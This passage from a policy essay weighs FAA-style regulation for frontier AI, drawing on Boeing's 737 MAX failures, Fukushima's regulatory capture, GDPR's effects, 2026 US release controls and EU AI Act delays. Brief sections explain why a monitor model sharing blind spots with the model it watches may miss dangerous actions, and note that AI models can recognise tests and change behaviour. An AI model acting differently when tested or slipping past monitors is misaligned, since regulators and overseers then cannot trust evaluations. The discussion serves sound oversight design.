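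The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design. The rule for derivatives was weak on cockpit warnings. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that shows pilots which of several simultaneous warnings matters most. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion before both crashes.

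Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest's first order was for 150 MAXs, so the requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. The promise gave Boeing a financial reason to make the new plane look as much like the old one as possible.

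But the MAX handled differently because its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which affected the plane's stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to avoid the FAA's procedure for examining new functions by describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes noted that calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this employee told the agency.

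MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The ban on catastrophic single failures should have prevented this, but it did not apply because Boeing had put an MCAS malfunction in a milder class. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and federal guidance allowed it to assume a four-second response. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

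In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. But in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

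Boeing had also certified an alert to tell pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert didn't work on most MAXs, which violated the rules. Boeing knew the alert didn't work and kept delivering the planes. As of September 2020, the FAA had not penalised the company for it.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had been close to crashing the day before, until a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit realised which switches to turn off.

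The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure but let the MAX keep flying. Its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was working on new software when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. As with the Davis-Besse reactor, the regulator had the power to stop operations but waited too long.

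### How much competition explains

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), which brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, is harder to accuse of partisanship, and it agreed with the House report on much of the central problem. It found that Boeing's certification documents had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and thought FAA staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

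In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees with FAA duties said they perceived "undue pressure". Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to reduce costs.

Boeing and Airbus both had to get their planes certified, so neither could undercut the other by selling an uncertified jet. But certification took time and money, so Boeing could still gain on Airbus by getting through it faster and more cheaply. The common rule stopped them from competing over whether to comply, but they could still compete to spend less time and money on complying. The same would probably happen in AI. A developer that must pass a test for dangerous capabilities could compete by persuading the testers that its new model is a minor update, or by choosing favourable assumptions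 about how people will use it.

Boeing's managers seem to have underestimated the danger rather than simply calculated that cutting corners would pay. Pressure to keep to the schedule made it harder for doubts to reach them. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company roughly $20 billion, more than 100 times what the discount on Southwest's first order could have cost. A well-informed company interested only in profit would have added a second sensor. A fine would not have corrected the managers' mistake unless someone outside the company had also known what its engineers knew.

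### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these gaps. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and about new information that affects those systems. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer that pressures them. Before the FAA delegates decisions about critical design features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

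One of the Act's reforms required modern crew-alerting systems on planes certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and it said that redesigning their cockpits would make them different from the MAXs already flying. Congress waived the requirement for both in return for other safety improvements. That may have been a reasonable trade, since pilots who switch between similar planes with different warnings can make mistakes, but it meant that Boeing benefited from missing the deadline.

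On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon, as Alaska Airlines flight 1282. The plug was a panel filling an opening for an emergency exit that the airline didn't need. Nobody died, but only because the plane was still fairly low and the seat beside the hole was empty.

This time the design was sound. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, reported in June 2025 that the four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the plug to let others repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check the bolts. The board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA, whose inspections had not made Boeing fix a recurring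 problem.

Boeing had a written procedure for removing parts, and its production certificate depended on following such procedures. Boeing repeatedly broke this rule, and the regulator failed to enforce it. The 2020 reforms had concentrated on design, where the previous disaster began.

The FAA responded by capping Boeing's production at 38 MAXs a month, and it raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025. The cap removed the reward for hurrying production beyond that limit, and it is the nearest thing in aviation to the pacing that Amodei wants for AI. But it applied only to Boeing, so Airbus was free to gain customers, which is a useful part of the punishment for a company that has broken the rules.

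In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one 737. The agency alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with FAA duties to approve a plane that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The alleged pressure came after Congress had made such interference punishable.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees with FAA duties, but warned that managers could still influence these employees' pay and layoff ranking. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization until mid-2028. After the crashes, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs and issued them itself. In September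 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

Few people in the industry seem to think that the FAA could do all the work itself, so it is more realistic to ask which decisions a company's own employees should never make. After the MAX, judging how dangerous a failure would be is a strong candidate, because that judgment determines how strict every later check is.

### What aircraft have that AI models lack

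Amodei based his June proposal for an AI regulator on the FAA. The biggest obstacle to copying the agency is that frontier AI has no agreed standard for failure. An aircraft engineer can say what counts as a catastrophic failure, how often one is allowed to happen, and which tests would show that a design meets that limit. AI developers can measure how well a model answers questions about making a virus, but no regulator has established what score makes a catastrophe likely or how small the chance of one has to be. SB 53 leaves those thresholds to each developer.

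Aviation standards also draw on a long record of use, including a century of crashes. A successful type of aircraft flies for decades, so airlines accumulate millions of hours of evidence about its parts. But developers replace frontier AI models within months, and a model's first year of use provides little evidence about rare misuse and less about how its successor might behave.

The redundancy that makes aircraft so reliable may work badly for AI. Two sensors are much safer than one only if they seldom fail together. A developer can use a second AI model to monitor the first, but if both were trained on similar data in similar ways, they may share blind spots. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action once in 100,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If those errors were independent, a dangerous action would get through once in 100 million tasks. If the monitor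 instead missed half of the dangerous actions because of shared blind spots, one would get through every 200,000 tasks.

Unlike a plane, an AI model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. People who want to misuse a model will look for inputs that its testers didn't try. The nearest equivalent in aviation is a manufacturer hiding a problem from the regulator, which was difficult to detect in the case of MCAS.

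A tester can run an AI model through millions of simulated tasks in a few days and repeat any that go wrong, while crashing prototype aircraft is expensive. Developers could also correct a fault in a hosted model everywhere at once, whereas Boeing had to wait for airlines to modify each plane. These advantages should make it easier to test for ordinary errors, which happen often enough to count, but they help less with a rare catastrophe that nobody knows how to simulate.

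Congress could fill some of the other gaps fairly soon. It could create an independent investigator for AI like the NTSB, which had no stake in defending the FAA's decisions when it examined the door plug. It could also require AI developers to disclose test results that contradict their safety case. A similar duty in aviation might have exposed the ten-second simulator result before either crash. Both measures could work without an agreed limit on the probability of disaster, and they would help regulators develop one.

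## Would the regulator favour some firms?

The developers' argument assumes that a regulator will hold every company to the same high standard. Critics instead expect regulatory capture, in which regulation favours the interests of some or all of the firms it covers over the public's. They use the term for three harms: rules that weaken over time, rules that shut out new firms, and officials who treat similar firms differently. These harms don't always occur together. For example, a rule too weak to protect anyone is usually cheap to follow, so it doesn't shut out new firms.

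### What would prove capture

Accusing a company of capture because it likes a law is much easier than proving it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set out a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with the historian David Moss. An accuser must say what policy would serve the public, precisely enough that evidence could prove the claim wrong. They must then show that actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and worked for it.

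Anthropic has worked for a testing law, but Congress hasn't passed one. The company's critics disagree about whether its proposals are too strict or too lax, so they also don't agree on which policy it is supposed to have displaced.

Regulators can be captured without being bribed, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Officials who know less than the companies have to ask them for advice, and the advice tends to suit the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description closely. That is a reason to expect attempts at capture, but it isn't evidence that any have succeeded.

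### The regulator at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and could demand documents. Its 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

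The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told the power companies to check their existing plants against them. The deadline was June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had made none of the necessary reinforcements to the three reactors that melted down. NISA knew the plant needed the reinforcements but did not insist that TEPCO make them.

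NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA never ordered TEPCO to prepare for this, and it kept no records of its own evaluations. It told the power companies they didn't need to consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write a report explaining why not. NISA did not respond to several requests for evidence of this, so the commission had to use parliament's legal powers to get it.

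The case comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter's test. The companies' trade federation lobbied to delay rules on severe accidents because its members feared lawsuits and expensive changes to their reactors. The rules stayed weaker than those abroad, and the accident showed that the public had needed stronger ones. The main doubt is how far the industry caused this weakness. The government wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, and the commission found that TEPCO relied on the ministry as well as influencing it, so NISA might have been lax even without the lobbying.

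Treating all the companies alike did not prevent this, because every company saves money when a regulator relaxes a common rule. Competitors who agree on little else can therefore lobby together for a weaker one. A frontier developer that sincerely wanted a common standard to protect it from careless rivals could still join those rivals a few years later in asking for a lower one.

### What AI policy experts feared

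The best-known study of capture in AI policy also found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts from government, universities and think tanks in January and February 2024 about which policies companies wanted and how the companies tried to get them. Two of the researchers independently categorised the answers, then compared their results.

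In most of the 17 interviews, experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three suggested that companies might use AI rules against their competitors. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another thought that AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't succeeded commercially. That reason no longer applies, as Anthropic's share offering showed.

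Agenda-setting was the most common method of influence, coming up in 15 interviews. A company can shape a law without writing it by deciding which dangers lawmakers discuss, or by publishing a voluntary safety policy that they then use as a template. A former congressional staff member said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because competitors would then have to match it at no extra cost to the large companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for formalising existing practice, which fits that motive. It also fits the innocent explanation that Anthropic adopted these practices because it thought they were right.

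Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The sample was small and not random, and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also recorded opinions about influence at a time when the United States had almost no AI rules to capture.

A newer study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), examined news articles published around large international AI events. It found 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are useful evidence of what companies attempt, but they can rarely show that a policy would have been different without the lobbying,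 which is the hardest part of Carpenter's test.

### What data protection law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides the clearest recent evidence on whether digital regulation shuts out small companies. It applies to almost any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

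Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers often can't tell in advance which app will succeed.

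In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These answers are probably the strongest evidence that the law caused some of the losses, though they don't show how many it caused.

The estimate of a third may well be too high. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no control group of apps that the law did not affect. They thought that other changes might better explain why so many apps disappeared. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that apps unaffected by the law are hard to find, because it covers companies all over the world.

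Regulation can also help large firms through their customers' choices. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supplied advertising, visitor statistics and other services to more than 27,000 websites during 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most. A website that fears a fine may drop a small supplier without checking whether it complies.

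Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because nobody was enforcing the law. The harm to competition may therefore not always be temporary.

### Whether thresholds protect small developers

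The GDPR has no general exemption for companies with low revenue, but most frontier AI laws and proposals have one. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of regulation without a revenue threshold than about the effects of SB 53.

The framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay would cover a model only if its training used more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose that complying takes 50 full-time staff who cost $400,000 each, or $20 million a year. This is an assumed figure, but it allows a rough comparison with what training costs:

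| Developer | Annual compliance cost of $20 million, as a share |
|---|---|
| Spends $1 billion on one training run | 2% of the cost of the run |
| Earns $500 million a year | 4% of revenue |
| Spends $15 million on a run of 10^25 operations | 133% of the cost of the run |

If the threshold were only 10^25 operations, the last developer would pay more for compliance than for computing. Adding a test of revenue or research spending would exempt that developer, unless it was unusually rich. At the frontier, compliance would have to cost many times more than $20 million to affect who could compete. So a well-designed threshold seems to answer most of the objection about fixed costs, as long as legislators keep both the computing test and the financial one.

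*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that some start-ups dispute whether the $500 million exemptions in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act spare them the burden. Frazier recommends looking at what the companies experience, which is sensible now that SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. The study of website suppliers suggests one way the start-ups could be right. If a bank's lawyers want an AI supplier to have the audit that Illinois will require of large developers, a start-up must pay for the audit or lose the contract, even though the law exempts it.

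### The interventions of June 2026

The United States has already tried government control over model releases on a small scale. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

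J. Benton Heath, writing for Just Security on 8 June, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Four days later the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action on one of them, Claude Fable 5, as a ban on its use by foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July.

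Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that Fable was safe. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the government based its action on verbal evidence and reported no expert-led evaluation. Companies had no reason to expect export controls, because the White House had not presented them as a possible response.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

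PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by then some people in the industry longed for the kind of regulation they had under President Biden. Their nostalgia is understandable, since Biden's rules were public and fairly light.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic had reason to suspect that it was being singled out. It had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over the military use of its models, and the department was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner cites this dispute and the administration's treatment of other opponents. His organisation often criticises Trump, but he allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

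The restriction on OpenAI is evidence against the suspicion that the government was simply targeting Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats it as showing that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry. But a general policy can still treat companies unequally. Anthropic lost two models that customers were already using for 19 days. OpenAI delayed the broad release of a new model by at least 12 days, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The difference might reflect the dangers of the models, the behaviour of the companies or the administration's opinion of each company.

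Outsiders can't tell which, because the government has kept its standards secret since it finished the voluntary framework in early August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

The developers' argument depends on the government treating companies equally as well as being able to stop releases, because delaying only one company helps its competitors. A week's difference probably matters little, but under the same unwritten rules officials could hold one developer's model for three months and clear another's in a week. That would use up most of the lead an American developer usually has.

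Arbitrary decisions also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the earlier example of two equal firms, a firm whose rival is safe earns 40 by running its safety programme and 62.5 by skipping it. If the regulator never blocks a careful firm, and a blocked firm loses all its sales, the regulator has to block careless firms at least 36% of the time. Now suppose that it also blocks careful firms 30% of the time, for political reasons or by mistake. A careful firm that gets blocked has still paid 10 for its programme, so its expected profit is

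0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25.

The regulator now has to block careless firms 60% of the time to bring their expected profit down to 25. A firm that expects its political connections to protect it has even less reason to pay for safety, and may profit more from strengthening those connections.

### Possible remedies

Published criteria would be the best safeguard against unequal treatment. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the executive order sets up a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a workable mandatory system would need. If the government published the pass mark and each model's result, a blocked company could check whether its rivals had met the same standard. The test questions would have to stay secret, because developers could train their models to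 answer them and some of the questions would concern weapons.

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission recommended that Japan's new regulator publish minutes of its meetings with power companies and politicians. Officials would find it awkward to ask a company to write the justification for its own exemption if the request would appear in published minutes.

Published criteria can still be too weak, and a regulator needs its own experts to recognise when they are. The commission blamed NISA's capture partly on its lack of expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for universities, auditors and other outside bodies. A levy on developers at a rate fixed by law could provide the money without making an assessor's income depend on pleasing a particular company. Congress would still have to avoid cutting this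 funding when the agency made an unpopular decision.

Competition between assessors could expose a lenient one, because a second assessor might find what the first had missed. But if developers choose their own assessors, competition can reward leniency. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a test of one solution with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these assigned auditors, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they visited polluted less. This would be harder to do for AI, because there are few qualified assessors and no instrument measures a model's danger as directly as a probe measures smoke. But an agency could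 still assign the assessors, which would also avoid the problem Boeing had with employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf.

Conner wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Court review would force officials to write down their reasons, which they apparently didn't do in June. It would do less to undo the damage, because a lawsuit can easily take longer than the 19 days for which Anthropic lost its models. A law could deal with this by making an emergency block expire after a week or two unless the agency published supporting evidence.

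Groups other than the regulated companies may also try to influence an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. These groups might use a powerful regulator to hold back competing products. Amodei's proposal to confine the blocking power to four catastrophic risks would make that harder, because a lawyers' association, for example, would struggle to argue that a program for drafting wills could help someone build a biological weapon.

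Limits on moving between government and industry are the hardest remedy to get right. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, also came up in their interviews. He co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Banning staff from working for a developer for a year or two after they leave the agency would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also put off the engineers the agency most needs. They can earn several times a government salary, and their knowledge would be out of date by the time the ban ended. A strict ban would probably require Congress to pay the agency's technical staff far more than most civil servants earn.

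## Can rules keep pace with the technology?

An honest regulator can still enforce an outdated rule. Suppose a law requires the two equal firms from the earlier example to spend 10 each on a safety programme, but two years later the programme covers only dangers that no longer matter. A new danger has appeared, and a precaution against it would also cost each firm 10. The law doesn't require this precaution, so each firm gains 22.5 by skipping it, whatever its rival does. Both skip it, and each earns 50 − 10 − 15 = 25. Each would earn 35 with no rule and 40 with an up-to-date rule.

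Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in a technology and the matching change in the rules. During that delay, firms again compete by skipping the precaution that matters, while still paying for an unnecessary one.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei mentioned this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his June essay when he explained why Anthropic had at first supported only disclosure laws.

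He had mixed feelings about California's SB 1047 in 2024 for the same reason. A year later he told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the bill's precise tests would have been "too rigid" and would soon have been out of date. In the June essay he adds some evidence from Anthropic's voluntary policies. He says that when the company wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for future models, items that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 95%, so it is probably best read as "nearly all".

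This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one against SB 1047, because the version Newsom vetoed left the choice of tests mostly to each developer.

Amodei's own proposal also has a fixed list of four risks, and the government could block a model only for one of them. That limit makes the power harder to abuse, but the government couldn't block a model for a fifth kind of risk until Congress amended the law. The four categories are broad, though, and "loss of control" should go out of date more slowly than any particular test for it.

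### A hundredfold in two years

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task that models complete in half of their attempts is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held while a bill spent two years in Congress, the length would double 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6), or increase about a hundredfold. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so they would then manage tasks of up to about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

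Two years is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The EU took 37 months to get from a proposal to final approval of its AI Act. California passed SB 53 within a year, but that law mostly requires disclosure. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is enough time on its own for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If it changed by 10%, the hundredfold increase would instead be about 67-fold or 170-fold. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

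It is much harder to know what a longer task length means for safety. A model that can do a programming job a hundred times as long is not a hundred times as dangerous. Success at tasks that a computer can check may not carry over to work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

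*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's chart, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October, which would make a hundredfold increase in practical ability less likely.

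Some rules would need little revision even if the trend continued. A duty to protect a model's parameters against theft, for example, could keep the same wording for years. But a test of whether a model can carry out a week-long cyberattack might go from impossibly hard to trivial before the law requiring it took effect.

### The EU's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the duties that matter most to frontier developers (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Slow legislation helped in this case, because a law passed within a year would not have covered the technology that soon became most important. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave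 final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

Several of the later steps were late:

| Step | Original date | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | First standard in October 2026; the others unfinished |
| Enforcement of the rules for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
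| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into other products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The code appeared about ten weeks late, which left developers 23 days to study it before their duties began.

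The technical standards were much later. The EU presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act, so without standards each company has to work out what the law requires. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one that August, and the only standard they had published by October 2026 covers quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

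The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Council approved it on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. A company that had already paid to comply was worse off than a rival that had waited, expecting a delay. If governments often postpone rules at the last minute, companies will learn to prepare late.

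Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gained time by delaying it. Her criticism is fair in one respect, because a delay gives the standards bodies longer to finish but does not by itself improve a poorly suited rule.

The postponement did not affect frontier developers' duties, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027. This exception matters less every month because developers replace their leading models quickly.

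Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

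*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The EU already has a law in force for frontier models, but the law still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

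### How a computing threshold ages

A threshold based on training computation becomes outdated in two opposite ways. More developers cross it every year, as Sacks complains, because chips get cheaper and companies get richer. Training methods also improve, so a model with a given ability needs less computation and may no longer reach the threshold.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years, so a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law in September 2025 would need only 10^25 by the end of 2027. Training it would then cost between $14 million and $21 million at the chip prices used earlier, and the act would impose no duties on its developer.

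Whether legislators should raise or lower the threshold depends on which danger they want to prevent. If they fear a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known virus, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. It should rise as frontier models advance if they mainly fear new abilities that nobody has prepared for, since defenders will have had time to adapt to older models, so a single threshold can't address both dangers. Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 criticised the bill's focus on the largest models, according to KQED. That criticism becomes stronger as smaller models improve.

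Governments can update the threshold, but some can do it faster than others. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a particular model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

Lehane wants national rules to depend on capability instead. Capability is closer to what people fear, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A law could solve this by requiring developers above a low computing threshold to run quick tests, then using the results to decide who has the full duties. The quick tests would need regular updates too.

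### Duties that name a result

A legislature can require a result instead of listing tests. For example, it might order developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and let them choose the method. Such a duty barely goes out of date, because it covers dangers that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

Companies interpret the rule before a court or regulator does. A developer that tests for six weeks is still at a competitive disadvantage to one that tests for six days, as it would be under a disclosure law, at least until a court or regulator decides that six days was too short. A court might decide that only after an accident.

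The EU's code of practice has a milder version of this problem. It asks developers to give "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for managing risk and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out 15 months after the code and analyses how to interpret this one commitment. Its detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities should make companies' practices more alike, but one company could still think five people are appropriate and another fifty.

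### Standards that an agency can revise

Congress could instead set the goal and let an agency write the tests. The agency could then replace a test without waiting for a new law. Of the designs meant to reduce lag, this one binds competitors most equally, because they all take the same test and the same officials grade the results.

The agency might still be slow, because American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and defend the final version in court, which can easily take more than a year. In the meantime, companies can know they have a duty that nobody has defined, as with the EU's missing standards. Congress could let the agency issue temporary tests immediately and hear objections afterwards. It could also make every test expire after a year unless the agency renewed it, so that companies didn't keep paying for tests that had become useless.

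### Developers' own frameworks

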